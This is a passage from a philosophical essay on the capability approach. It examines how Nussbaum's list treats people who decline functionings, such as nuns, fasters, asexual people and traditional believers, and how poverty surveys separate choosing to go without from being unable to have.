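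The argument from endorsement depends on step 2, a psychological claim that Intropi supports with invented cases. Some evidence points the other way. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose one of their own prints to keep. Students who could exchange their print later liked it less than students who could not. A photograph matters much less than a marriage or a religious order, but the result shows that people sometimes endorse a choice more when they cannot go back on it.

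### Vows and unwelcome options

Many people who take vows would not be surprised by the result with the photography students. A vow of lifelong celibacy settles a question so that the person no longer has to ask it. On the best-element rule this makes no sense, because adding an option to a set can never lower its value. The person can always ignore the new option and take what she would have taken before.

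The rule fails when an option changes how other people behave. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that having fewer choices can help a person. A night cashier, for example, is safer if he cannot open the safe, because robbers have no reason to threaten him. An option can also change what the person does later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him.

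A nun who has vowed to remain celibate can still leave her order and marry, and she keeps her vow by choosing not to. If the state made it impossible for her to marry, she would no longer have anything to keep. A legal right to leave is therefore compatible with a vow, and may even be part of what makes the vow an achievement. The right is less helpful to someone who doubts her own strength and wants others to hold her to her word, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

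The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that an option can leave someone worse off even if they never take it. If someone invites you to dinner, you can still stay home, but only by declining the invitation. Velleman is concerned about patients whom the law allows to ask for death. Other people may then expect them to justify staying alive, and a patient who would rather live may be worse off for having to give reasons.

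An abstainer may face a milder form of this. In a village where every woman covers her hair, nobody asks any of them why. When some women stop, the others begin to seem to have made a choice, and neighbours, employers or journalists may want them to explain it. A government cannot prevent all of this, but it can avoid adding to it. Public canteen staff don't have to ask a resident every day why she hasn't eaten, and a clinic can tell people once that a service exists and let them return if they want it.

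### Practices that people take as given

The sociologist Peter Berger argued in *The Heretical Imperative* (1979) that modern societies turn religion from a matter of fate into a matter of choice. The word "heresy" comes from a Greek word for choosing, and Berger thought that modern believers must choose even if they would rather not. A woman may say the same prayers as her grandmother, but if she lives among people of many faiths and of none, she knows she could stop.

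Refined functionings describe the change exactly. The grandmother's practice was (pray | {pray}) and the granddaughter's is (pray | {pray, not pray}). Sen and Nussbaum would generally prefer the second. Some believers would prefer the first, because they think obedience is best when it never occurs to a person to do anything else. A state that secures the option not to pray for everybody cannot also secure this kind of obedience, so these believers lose something.

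How much they lose depends partly on whether prayer was ever the only option in the grandmother's set. In many communities people took a practice for granted because those who abandoned it lost their families or their livelihoods. Where that was so, people could already abandon the practice, and the state has changed only the consequences of doing so.

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood questions the importance of choice more deeply in *Politics of Piety* (2005). In the 1990s she did fieldwork in Cairo with women who met in mosques to study Islamic texts and train themselves in virtue. Feminist scholars have often looked for women's agency in resistance to the norms of a male-dominated society. Mahmood argues that these scholars assume a universal desire for freedom, and that people also exercise agency when they work to live up to a norm.

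One of the women was outgoing by nature and worried that it would be hypocritical to act modestly when she did not feel modest. She came to think that she should behave modestly until the feeling followed. Another woman struggled to get up for the dawn prayer and asked a more experienced woman for advice, who told her to look at how she behaved during the rest of the day. On this understanding, people act in order to acquire the right desires, and an action does not have to express a desire that the person already has.

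It may therefore be too early to ask, as Olsaretti's account would require, whether such a woman really endorses her modesty. She is still trying to become someone who does. She may also hope that immodesty will eventually stop attracting her, and would count it as a success if the option came to mean nothing to her.

Like a nun who has vowed obedience, these women could reject Nussbaum's argument from practical reason and still want the state to leave them free to attend the mosque. They also relied on several capabilities on Nussbaum's list, including the abilities to read, travel across the city and meet in public. One of them, Abir, kept attending lessons although her husband objected, and defended herself to him with religious arguments. She used her freedom to disobey him in order to submit more fully to God. Mahmood's evidence shows that people can benefit from an opportunity without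 valuing choice, so it gives no reason to withhold the opportunity.

### When members can leave

Options can also affect a community as a whole. In Orthodox Judaism, a full communal service requires ten adult men. If a small town has twelve and three leave, the remaining nine can no longer hold one. Their capability sets have shrunk, though no law has changed and they have done nothing. People who expect this may move away early, which makes it happen sooner.

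Communities that hold property in common face a related difficulty. The Hutterites, a Christian group who live on collective farms, own almost nothing individually. When a colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church, they sued for a share of its assets. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them, so men who had worked there for years left with nothing. If they had won, every later departure could have forced the colony to give up land or machinery.

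The usual liberal reply is that nobody has a right to other people's membership. The nine men in the town are entitled to pray together, but not to have the other three stay so that they can. If a community would collapse once its members were free to leave, some of them were there against their will, and they have a stronger claim than those who miss them. Nussbaum's view that entitlements belong to individuals leads to the same conclusion.

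The reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop people from leaving, but it does less for those who stay. They have lost something of value, and a man who wanted to pray with his neighbours is not comforted by knowing that they had a right to leave. Nobody in the town was necessarily there against his will, and the three who left may have been content until a better job came up elsewhere.

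The reply is also incomplete for people who want to leave. A woman may be legally free to go but have no money, little schooling and no friends outside, and she may expect to lose her children. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that women often have a much less realistic chance of leaving than men, though they may have more reason to go. By Nussbaum's standard, such a woman lacks the capability to leave. To secure it, the state would have to provide schooling, housing or a share of communal property, each of which changes the community more than a legal right to leave does.

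Making a tradition easier to leave does not always destroy it. The Amish live among people with other ways of life, and their numbers in the United States have roughly doubled every twenty years, mainly because they have large families and most of their children join the church. But baptised members who leave may face shunning, so it is hard to tell how many stay freely.

A government can't make the three men stay in the town, but it can make it easier for the other nine to remain observant. Orthodox Jews do not drive on the Sabbath, so they need to live within walking distance of a synagogue. Planning rules that allowed more homes near a larger congregation would let the nine keep praying with others without taking anything from the men who left.

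## Does a list of capabilities still favour some ways of life?

A government that changes its planning rules to help a congregation because religious freedom is on a list of capabilities has taken a view of what matters in a human life, even though nobody has to join the congregation. Some citizens will not share that view.

Critics who say that Nussbaum's list favours some ways of life may mean that the state will push people into functionings. Making capabilities the goal of policy answers most of that complaint, because nobody then has to eat, vote or pray. Critics may instead mean that the state takes sides when it chooses which opportunities to secure. This is a charge of perfectionism, and it can be true even if the state never pressures anyone. For example, if a town builds a theatre because play is on the list, a resident who thinks that play wastes a life can stay at home but still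 object that his government regards his life as missing something.

Not every capability theorist has to worry that a list favours some ways of life. In *Capabilitarianism*, Robeyns (2016) rejects Nussbaum's claim that all political theories based on capabilities must be politically liberal, so a theorist could accept that the approach is perfectionist and defend it as such. Nussbaum can't, because she asks citizens to endorse the list for political purposes only and has written that it would be inappropriate for politics to adopt any one comprehensive view of ethical value.

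### Does every good life need every item?

Arneson, who thinks that a capability is pointless if it improves nobody's life, also doubts that every good life needs every item on the list. A mathematician who works alone and takes no interest in animals or politics may lead a very good life by any ordinary standard. Nussbaum can reply that the mathematician should be able to take part in politics, even if she never does. But Nussbaum also describes the items as "of central importance in any human life", and the mathematician might have been no worse off without the chance to keep a dog.

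Nussbaum could make the weaker claim that the state should secure every opportunity on her list for everybody because it can't predict who will want which ones. But that doesn't show that a life without one of these opportunities falls short of human dignity, which is her test for including it.

How Nussbaum chose the items on her list matters here. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, finds that she used three methods. She has studied how people in many times and places understood themselves, especially in their myths and stories. She has asked what a life must include for us to call it human. And she has proposed a dialogue across cultures, in which people with different views look for a list they can all live under.

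Katzer doubts that either of the first two methods leads to liberal principles such as equal political rights, since many traditional stories assume that men should rule women. He thinks the dialogue can, but only because Nussbaum brings to it an idea of dignity that already contains a strong view of human equality. On his reading, her liberal principles rest on equality and not mainly on what is good for people.

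If Katzer is right, part of the list is not perfectionist. A Christian and an atheist can agree that the state owes them equal votes and equal freedom of conscience because they are equals, while still disagreeing about what makes a life good. It is harder to justify play, or contact with animals and plants, by appealing to equality. For those items, Nussbaum still seems to need a claim about what is good for human beings.

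### Paying for what one rejects

The political theorist Eric Nelson argued in 2008 that several kinds of people could not join Nussbaum's overlapping consensus. His examples, which Begon quotes, include a celibate who believes that sexual satisfaction is sinful and a misanthrope who sees no value in associating with other people. A third person thinks that laughter is a cruel expression of hatred, as Descartes did, or that it expresses vanity, as Hobbes did. The last is a Christian Scientist, whose church relies on prayer for healing and who thinks it wrong to use blood transfusions and many other techniques of Western medicine.

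People who object to a capability on the list could decline what the state offers, but they would still have to pay for it. Nelson points out that a person who thinks sex is sinful may have to fund somebody else's Viagra.

The philosophers Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell add a character they call the Humourless Warrior, who has no capacity for humour and prefers to settle conflicts by fighting. He argues that aggression is as human as laughter and asks why the state supports the capability for one and not for the other. He also objects that he has to pay taxes for other people's play, which he considers worthless, and that his school will have tried to teach him to enjoy it.

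Nussbaum answers the first complaint by saying that only some human abilities have a moral claim on us, and that the ability to be cruel does not. Claassen and Düwell reply that she is then selecting abilities by a moral standard rather than by the idea of a human life, and needs to explain that standard to the Warrior. This seems fair as a criticism of her early work. Her later appeal to dignity supplies a standard, though it is only as precise as the idea of dignity.

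Begon thinks Nussbaum can deal with most of these people, because someone who does not value a functioning for himself may still recognise what it means to others. This reply works better for some of them than for others.

It works best for the Christian Scientist, who already values health and objects only to some ways of getting it. It also works fairly well for the Warrior, who finds humour useless to him but need not think that other people's lives would be just as good without it. The misanthrope dislikes affiliation, but on Nussbaum's list it includes protection against discrimination. He has his own reason to accept that part, since a man who avoids company still wants a landlord to treat him fairly.

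Someone who thinks laughter expresses hatred can't treat it as a harmless pleasure he doesn't share, because he believes it is bad for everyone. But he may not object to chess or swimming, which a capability for play also includes.

The celibate is the hardest case. If he thinks that sexual satisfaction corrupts whoever seeks it, he cannot honestly say that it adds value to anybody's life. He can still say that other people are entitled to decide for themselves, just as many believers support freedom of worship for religions they think false. But then he is respecting their right to choose without conceding that what they choose has any value.

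That difference matters because of how Begon corrects Nelson. Nelson treats the overlapping consensus as agreement about what everybody wants an entitlement to. On Begon's reading, Nussbaum first seeks agreement about which functionings are essential to a dignified life, and only then argues that people are entitled to the opportunity for them. A libertarian can therefore join the consensus on food, because he agrees that people need to eat even if he denies that anyone owes them a meal. But this reading makes the consensus harder for the celibate to join, because he can accept the entitlement but must first agree that the functioning is essential to a dignified life.

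The complaint about taxes is weaker than it looks, because pacifists pay for armies, childless people pay for schools, and the celibate relies on police whom other taxpayers fund. Begon argues that citizens who regard each other as free and equal should not resent paying for activities they do not value.

A citizen has a stronger complaint if he always pays and never benefits. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents pays 20 a year for recreation, and the council spends all 20,000 on comedy. The Warrior pays his 20 and gets nothing. If the council counted boxing as recreation and spent some of the money on a gym, he would, like everyone else, pay for some things he dislikes and use others. How much the list favours some lives therefore depends partly on how broadly officials describe its items.

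### A capability that a person cannot have

All the people in Nelson's examples could do what they refuse to do, but Begon thinks the more serious problem concerns people who could not. Nussbaum includes "opportunities for sexual satisfaction" under bodily integrity. A celibate monk has such opportunities. No law or stigma stops him, he understands what he is giving up, and giving it up means something to him.

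An asexual person feels no sexual desire. She may be physically able to have sex, and may choose to do so for a partner's sake, but Begon argues that she cannot get sexual satisfaction from it. Their two capability sets, as far as this functioning goes, are:

Monk = {satisfaction, no satisfaction}

Asexual person = {no satisfaction}

In Sen's comparison of fasting and starving, the monk resembles the person who fasts and the asexual person resembles the one who starves. The asexual person cannot achieve the functioning, so she is below the threshold of a central capability and, on Nussbaum's theory, suffers an injustice. Yet nobody has deprived her of anything, and she may be entirely content.

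Begon makes a similar argument about some autistic people. Nussbaum's description of affiliation includes being able to engage in social interaction and to imagine another person's situation. Some autistic people find this very difficult and still think their lives are going well, and many in the neurodiversity movement want understanding rather than a cure.

Autism is a less clear example than asexuality. The sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people find each other hard to understand, so the difficulty does not lie only with the autistic person. Where he is right, other people limit an autistic person's capability for affiliation, and Nussbaum can treat this as a social barrier like any other.

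When people reject an item on her list, Nussbaum often replies that they would come to value it if they had some experience of it, as people do with literacy. But an asexual person cannot get the relevant experience of sex while she remains asexual, so no future consensus on that item could include her. Begon concludes that Nussbaum must either drop the item or leave such people out of the consensus. Dropping it would be a loss to the many people for whom sex is a central part of life.

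Another reply is that the state owes people only the social conditions for a capability. Nussbaum says something like this in *Women and Human Development* about goods that no government can guarantee, such as emotional health. An asexual person who faces no legal or social obstacles would then have received everything the state owes her, and would suffer no injustice. But she would still lack something on the public list of what a dignified human life includes.

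### Two reasons for the same law

Suppose doctors discovered a treatment that gave asexual people sexual desire. Making it available would give an asexual person the missing capability, and she could turn it down. That looks like what Nussbaum recommends for the person who fasts.

Nussbaum comes close to this position in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), where she discusses the philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has profound cognitive disabilities. Begon quotes her as saying that we could cure such a condition because it is "good, indeed important" for a human being to function in these ways. Nussbaum does not decide whether the same holds for Down's syndrome, Asperger's syndrome, blindness or deafness.

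Begon objects to the reason for offering a treatment, not to the offer itself, which some people would welcome. If the state provides the treatment because a dignified life requires the functioning, it tells people who refuse that they are living without dignity, and letting them refuse does not remove the insult. Nussbaum herself calls this "expressive subordination", meaning that the reasons a state gives for its policy publicly rank some people below others.

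Begon illustrates the point with two justifications that a government could offer an atheist for protecting religious expression:

1. Religious expression is a good and important human functioning, and a dignified life requires the opportunity for it.
2. Religious expression is part of some reasonable views of the good life, so people are entitled to the opportunity for it.

The law, the cost and the atheist's options are the same under both justifications. To accept the first, she must agree that religion is valuable in any human life, but to accept the second, she need only agree that some reasonable people live by it.

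A law can insult someone even if it leaves her options as they were, because officials act on the reasons behind it. A clinic that accepts the first kind of reason might print a leaflet saying that treatment can restore a full life to asexual patients. A clinic that accepts the second could say that treatment exists for those who want to change, and it would have as much reason to train its doctors not to treat asexuality as an illness.

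Nussbaum may not always rely on the first kind of justification. Her list protects liberty of conscience, which an atheist uses as much as a believer does, and her comparison of capabilities with Rawls's primary goods suggests a justification closer to the second kind. Begon's objection therefore seems to succeed more against the items that Nussbaum ties to a particular achievement, such as sexual satisfaction, than against the list as a whole.

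### Freedom whatever its content

The second justification separates the value of having an opportunity from the value of using it. In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Carter (2014) asks how far capability theorists can take that separation. He examines three accounts of how functionings and capabilities are related, and argues that each retains some paternalism, to differing degrees.

Nussbaum's remarks are consistent with several accounts of this kind. She says that capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used them, which could mean that they matter only for the sake of functionings. She also says that freedom has value in itself, which could mean that capabilities and functionings both matter in themselves. On either view, officials would sometimes have a reason to make a fasting woman eat. They would have no such reason if only capabilities mattered, as her remarks about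 the goal of legislation could suggest.

The last position is close to the account that Carter considers the least paternalist. He argues that even on this account the state cares about specific capabilities and needs a separate list of functionings to pick them out. A state that guarantees the freedom to eat but not the freedom to own a violin has judged that eating matters more.

According to Carter, capability theorists move back and forth between capabilities and functionings. They emphasise capabilities because they fear paternalism, but return to functionings because they also fear fetishism, which means valuing opportunities without regard to what people get out of them.

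He proposes a fourth account, in which freedom has value whatever it is a freedom to do. He argues that only this account removes every trace of paternalism, and that nothing within the capability approach rules it out. According to Begon, this account implies that the state should, as far as possible, give people money to pursue whatever capabilities they like, instead of providing a particular one, for example through an operation to restore mobility.

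This would suit the Warrior, who could spend his share on boxing lessons, and it would insult nobody. But it would then be hard to say why the state owes anyone anything in particular. Suppose a woman who cannot walk is given 20,000, the cost of an operation, and buys a violin instead. Her neighbour, who can walk but can't afford a violin either, gets nothing. The natural explanation for the difference is that walking matters more than playing the violin, which is the kind of judgment the fourth account was supposed to avoid.

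Carter could answer that being unable to walk closes off so many other activities that it leaves a person with much less freedom overall. He argued in an earlier book, *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), that one can measure overall freedom. Nussbaum would reject a single scale because she thinks health, bodily integrity and education differ in kind and that any common measure distorts them.

An example from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor supports her. In 1979 he compared Britain with Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Someone who only counted restrictions might conclude that Albanians were freer than Londoners, who could worship as they liked but had to stop at red lights several times a day. Carter's measure is more sophisticated, but any total allows a large enough gain in one freedom to make up for the loss of another. Religious minorities therefore have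 good reason to prefer a list on which freedom of worship has its own threshold.

### Control over parts of a life

Begon wants to keep a list but change what is on it. She would ask people to agree on which domains of life they need to control, whereas Nussbaum asks which functionings are essential. A capability for nourishment would then mean being able to decide how, or whether, one is nourished. Control over sexual expression would replace opportunities for sexual satisfaction on the list.

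A religious conservative, a believer in free love and Nelson's celibate could all agree that this kind of control is important, though each would use it differently. An asexual person can also have it. Some asexual people have sexual relationships, others have romantic ones without sex and others have neither, so an asexual person still has choices to make, and being able to refuse sex may matter a great deal to her.

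The change would also affect what people receive. A state that aims to enable deaf people to hear will provide cochlear implants, which give some of them a sense of sound. If it aims to give them control over their sensory lives, it will also provide sign language interpreters, visible traffic signals and schooling in a language they can follow.

Three residents with different needs show how the approaches compare:

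| Resident | Nussbaum's list | Carter's proposal | Begon's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An asexual woman | The treatment, if it exists | Money, if she counts as less free | The treatment if she wants it, and public education about asexuality |
| A woman who cannot walk and wants a violin | The operation | Money, which she may spend on the violin | The operation or other help with getting about, but no violin |
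| The Warrior | Recreation, perhaps of a kind he dislikes | Money, if he counts as less free | Some support for martial arts clubs |

Begon can reject a claim to a violin because, unlike Carter, she specifies which parts of life are matters of justice. This may leave some perfectionism in her view, since she admits that one can pick out the important domains only by considering the valuable things people might do in them. She replies that each domain contains many functionings, that people with varied experience should help to define it, and that the state does not rank one choice within it above another.

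It seems reasonable for a state to take some view of what is important, since otherwise it could not explain why it runs hospitals. Lowry (2011) argues in *Perfectionism for Neutralists* that at least one familiar kind of liberal neutrality even requires a limited perfectionism, which he derives from Sen's criticism of Rawls's primary goods.

Another problem with the proposal is that control comes in degrees, and it is hard to say how much is enough. In the town canteen, control over how one is nourished would plainly cover a kosher meal, but a resident who wanted truffles every day could appeal to the same wording. A standard of adequate food has a natural limit, and Begon leaves the details of policy aside.

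She also accepts that people will use their control in ways that others find appalling. She would let an adult choose to have a healthy limb removed, and thinks a consistent liberal should say the same. The Warrior could fight willing opponents, but the state would not supply him with victims, because nobody may use a capability to push someone else below a threshold.

Some religious people will object that control is itself a liberal value. Begon replies that a person may use her control to choose a life in which she exercises very little, as a nun does when she takes a vow of obedience. This is a weaker answer to a conservative who objects to other people controlling their own sexual lives. Begon says she is criticising Nussbaum from within liberalism, and she does not try to defend liberalism to people who reject it.

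Nussbaum could adopt part of the proposal with a small change to her list. Her item on bodily integrity already includes choice in matters of reproduction, and she could replace opportunities for sexual satisfaction with choice in matters of sexual expression. Begon thinks that accepting the whole proposal would require larger changes, since Nussbaum would have to stop describing certain functionings as valuable in any life and give up the policies she defends on that ground.

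### One capability in place of ten

Claassen has since proposed his own solution, which centres on a single capability. He calls it navigational agency, according to *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism*, a review of his book in Liberal Currents. People have it when they can choose which social practices to enter and leave, and can settle conflicts between those practices for themselves. For example, someone who belongs to a church and a trade union has it if she can leave either, and can decide what to do when a strike falls on a holy day.

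Claassen calls his theory moderately perfectionist. Under it, the state openly promotes this one kind of agency, with whatever food, schooling and property it requires, and supports no other view of the good life. Claassen can therefore identify which freedoms matter and has a clear rule for leaving capabilities off the list.

The reviewer thinks that the rule leaves too much off the list. Members of a group that has suffered racial oppression might all be able to run their own lives and still be poorer and less healthy than other citizens, and it would be hard to explain what was wrong using the theory. The theory also gives the state little reason to prevent cruelty to animals or the extinction of species. The reviewer suggests that Nussbaum's list, which other cultures can revise, might accommodate more kinds of people than Claassen's single value does.

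Traditional believers have a further reason to prefer Nussbaum's longer list. Some of them care about health, family and worship but attach little importance to moving freely between social practices. Nussbaum's list includes several things they want for their own sake. Claassen would offer them the same food and schooling, but as a means to a kind of independence that some believers, such as nuns, may have vowed to give up.

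## How can one tell a declined functioning from a denied one?

Nussbaum's argument protects people who refuse something they could have had. A nun who has taken a vow of poverty and a destitute woman may both own nothing, but the state owes the destitute woman help that the nun has turned down. Officials can see that neither woman owns anything, but it is much harder to see whether either could have owned more.

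### Working back from what people do

A capability set consists mostly of lives a person does not lead. The faster in Sen's example could live in any of four ways, but a survey will record only one. Statisticians therefore usually infer capabilities from functionings. This works when a woman votes, since she must have been able to vote, even if someone pressed her to. But if she stays at home on election day, statisticians can't tell from that alone whether she was unable to vote or didn't want to.

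How strongly going without something points to deprivation depends on how many people would decline it. Let d be the share of a population that has no access to something, and r the share of those with access who decline it. Among the people who go without:

share who lack access = d / (d + (1 − d) × r)

Suppose a tenth of a town lacks access to adequate food, and a tenth lacks access to a place of worship. If only 1% of the people who could eat adequately choose not to, about 92% of the undernourished lack access to adequate food. If 30% of the people who could attend a place of worship stay away, only about 27% of those who don't attend lack access to one.

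Across a whole country, undernourishment is a fair sign that people cannot get food. It is a poorer sign in a community where many people fast, because more people there decline food they could get. A national average for how often people decline food will mislead officials about such communities. Not attending worship is a poor sign almost everywhere that people are unable to attend. Not voting is also a poor sign that people are unable to vote, except where voting is compulsory and almost everyone who can vote does.

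Officials could simply ask people why they go without. The difficulty is that people's answers depend on what they have learned to expect.

### Preferences that deprivation has shaped

An adaptive preference is one that deprivation has shaped, so that a person stops wanting what she cannot have. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster named this problem after Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster had in mind an unconscious escape from the frustration of wanting something out of reach. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter of Robeyns's book on LibreTexts, explains that adaptation can take other forms too.

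In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman she met. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest any of this because she thought it could not change. Yet she firmly defended her bodily integrity, so she had adapted to some injustices but not others.

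In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said they were cleaner.

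The women in Andhra Pradesh had not declined anything, because they didn't know that they were malnourished. A Muslim who fasts in Ramadan knows that she is going without food and can say why. Jayamma is harder to classify, because she could see that men earned more. If a survey had asked her whether she wanted higher wages, she might have said no, and a nun might have given much the same answer.

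### The test of going back

In choosing political principles, Nussbaum gives weight to a habit of having something on her list but not to an equally strong habit of doing without it. This looks circular, so she offers evidence that the two habits differ. Women who have learned to read, obtained clean water or gained political rights do not want to return to their earlier lives. She thinks none of the stories she tells could plausibly happen in reverse.

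One item on Nussbaum's own list, a relationship with animals and nature, does badly on this test. Scandinavian participants in her discussions insisted on including it, but some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item frivolous when people were suffering. Nussbaum observes that people used to nature can get used to living without it, and vice versa. She keeps the item but is less confident about it.

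Women who learn to read do not give up literacy, but this is an easy case because nobody can unlearn reading at will. Women do sometimes give up paid work for a traditional life at home, or return to wearing the veil. Nussbaum replies that they have changed how they live without giving up the capability to live otherwise. Her view would be challenged if women who had experienced all the central capabilities chose, informed and unafraid, to deny them to every woman. She mentions Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman who regretted having stopped veiling but vehemently opposed making the veil compulsory for all Pakistani women when a political lobby asked for her help.

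This sets a very high bar, since a woman could think that an opportunity had done her no good and still not want to ban it for others. The history of women's suffrage gives Nussbaum some support, though. Many British and American women campaigned against it before women won the vote, and few campaigned to repeal it afterwards.

The test is more useful for identifying people who abstain by choice. If a woman has lived both with and without something and then chooses to go without, that is strong evidence that she is declining it. Hamida Khala's wish to return to the veil would meet this standard. The test can't help with people who have never lived any other way, as is the case for many in strict religious communities.

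### Listening to traditional women

Critics object that this way of thinking dismisses what many women in poor countries say about their own lives. *Minds of Their Own* (2002), by the philosopher Uma Narayan, discusses the women of the Pirzada, a Sufi community in Old Delhi. They found veiling uncomfortable and knew that seclusion had limited their schooling, but veiling also expressed their modesty and gave them standing. Narayan warns against treating such women as "prisoners of patriarchy", who veil only because others force them, or as its "dupes", who want whatever they were raised to want.

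Suppose that a woman in this position would lose her family's respect if she stopped veiling. Her capability set would then be:

P = {(veiled, respected), (unveiled, disgraced)}

A woman may honestly prefer to wear a veil and keep her family's respect rather than go unveiled and be disgraced. She has declined the second combination, but she has never been able to go unveiled and keep her family's respect. Asking her whether she chose the veil will not reveal this, because she could truthfully answer yes.

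Okin criticised Nussbaum's method in *Poverty, Well-Being, and Gender* (2003). She thought Nussbaum's list of capabilities owed more to Aristotle than to any wide knowledge of poor women's lives, and she pointed to studies in which large numbers of poor people had described their own needs. Nussbaum answered in *On Hearing Women's Voices* (2004) that the women's stories illustrate her philosophical argument but are not its basis. In her view, what people say under the influence of poverty and fear cannot by itself settle what they are owed.

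Nussbaum had changed the list after listening to women in India. She had given property rights little prominence until she found that these women cared intensely about owning land in their own names, and she concluded that her earlier thinking had been muddled. This weakens the charge that she did not listen, but it also supports Okin, because a philosopher's list had given too little weight to something that poor women could have told her was important.

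The American philosopher Serene Khader tries to take women's reasons more seriously in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is bad for a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were also bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. She wants development workers to treat this judgment as a suspicion and test it by talking with the person. The last condition excludes most religious abstinence, since a devout Muslim doesn't stop fasting in Ramadan when she becomes richer.

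Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences need not be irrational. One of Sen's main examples of adaptation is a survey from 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. Khader points out that a widow whose circumstances are unlikely to change may have good reason to prefer that her children eat first.

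Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, uses the widows to separate two ideas. A preference may be a poor guide to a person's own interests, or it may be a poor guide to what justice entitles her to. Her examples fill all four combinations:

| | Poor guide to her interests | Good guide to her interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Poor guide to what justice requires** | A kidnap victim who has grown attached to her captor | A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat |
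| **No problem for justice** | The fox, who has no right to the grapes | Someone who wants to be well nourished |

On this account, an official can refuse to treat the widow's contentment as evidence about how much health care widows should get, without implying that she reasons badly. Begon thinks we may set a preference aside if the person formed it while lacking the central capabilities. Nussbaum counts people's views only if they value the capabilities, so only those who already agree with her list can help to justify it. Begon requires only that they have had the capabilities.

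Begon compares a member of a religious order with a woman in a patriarchal society who wants equally few comforts. The member of the order had alternatives, was better informed and was free from outside pressure, so her rejection of comfort is reliable evidence. Setting aside the other woman's preference would not license anyone to force comforts on her. Begon is asking whose views should shape the list, and she thinks capability theorists are unlikely to use adaptive preferences as a reason to make people function.

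This account is the most helpful of these for someone who wants to respect religious abstinence, because it makes the content of the preference irrelevant. But it can't identify abstainers by itself, because applying it requires knowing whether a person had the central capabilities when she formed her preference. An official would still have to find out about her schooling, her money and what happened to others who refused.

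### "Cannot afford" and "do not want"

Poverty researchers face the same problem when they ask people what they own. In 1979 the British sociologist Peter Townsend counted people as deprived if they lacked certain customary things, whatever the reason. *Review of the UK Material Deprivation Measures* (McKnight, Bucelli and colleagues, 2024) reproduces his twelve indicators, which included fresh meat on at least four days a week, a Sunday joint and a party on a child's last birthday. A prosperous vegetarian Hindu family would have scored two deprivation points for its diet. Jehovah's Witnesses, who do not celebrate birthdays, would have scored one for each child who had no party.

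In 1981 David Piachaud objected that Townsend had ignored people's tastes. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley then introduced the method that most surveys now follow in some form. *A new approach to the direct consensual measurement of poverty* (Hallerod, 1994) describes how they asked which of 35 items were necessary, and counted an item as a necessity if more than half the population said so. They then sorted the items each person lacked into "don't have and don't want" and "don't have and can't afford". Only items a person could not afford counted, so the Hindu family would have a deprivation score of zero.

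Food insecurity questionnaires include the reason for going without food in the question itself. The US Department of Agriculture's questionnaire, developed in the 1990s, asks whether adults ever skipped meals "because there wasn't enough money for food". The department explains that this wording leaves out people who fast voluntarily or diet to lose weight. The scale that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization uses in many countries asks about going without food "because of a lack of money or other resources".

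These questions work for the faster, since she can answer no. They work less well for the observant Jew at the town canteen. He has money for lunch and the kitchen has food, so he might also answer no to the American question, though he cannot eat anything on the menu. A question about money identifies only one kind of barrier. McKnight and colleagues use the term "constrained lack" for going without because of any constraint, whether a disability or a shortage of money.

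### Do the answers track poverty?

The method relies on people who say "do not want" meaning it. In Britain, pensioners' answers raised the first doubts about this. The UK government (2011) reported that its standard questions did not suit pensioners because they tended to answer "do not want" rather than "cannot afford", and it introduced a new set for them in 2008/09. One possible reason pensioners look less deprived than their incomes suggest is that they have adapted to having less. Another, raised by Berthoud, Blekesaune and Hancock, is that older people get a better basic standard of living out of the same income.

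In 2006 the Swedish sociologist Björn Halleröd looked for adaptive preferences in Swedish survey data and found that they remained a problem even after researchers had refined the questions. In *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, Crettaz and Suter (2013) used the Swiss Household Panel to follow about 1,300 Swiss-born citizens from 2006 to 2010. They counted the years in which each person's household had less than 60% of the median income. They then compared people with similar current incomes, education, work and households, looking at what they lacked in 2010 and whether they gave lack of money as the reason.

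| What the survey counts | Effect of each extra year in poverty |
| --- | --- |
| Lacking three or more of nine items for want of money, among people missing the same number | Odds fall by 12.8% |
| Lacking three or more of nine items for want of money | Odds fall by 14.6% |
| Lacking more items, for any reason | Odds fall by 0.6% |
| Unaffordable items, weighted by how many people think each one necessary | Score rises by 0.18 points out of 100 |

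The first row is the most direct test. Five years in poverty halved the odds of counting as deprived, so a person who would otherwise have had a 50% chance had about a 34% chance, though she lacked just as many things. If "do not want" recorded only taste, her past poverty should have made little difference to her answer. Some people may also have known that they could not afford an item but been embarrassed to say so, and the survey would misclassify them in the same way.

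Past poverty hardly affected the number of things that people lacked, which is what Townsend had counted. Crettaz and Suter were more surprised that it hardly affected the weighted index either, because that index also depends on people saying that they cannot afford things. They suggest that people find it harder to get used to doing without what most others regard as necessary. If they are right, such an index would work better for measuring access to food than access to something only a minority values, such as a place to pray.

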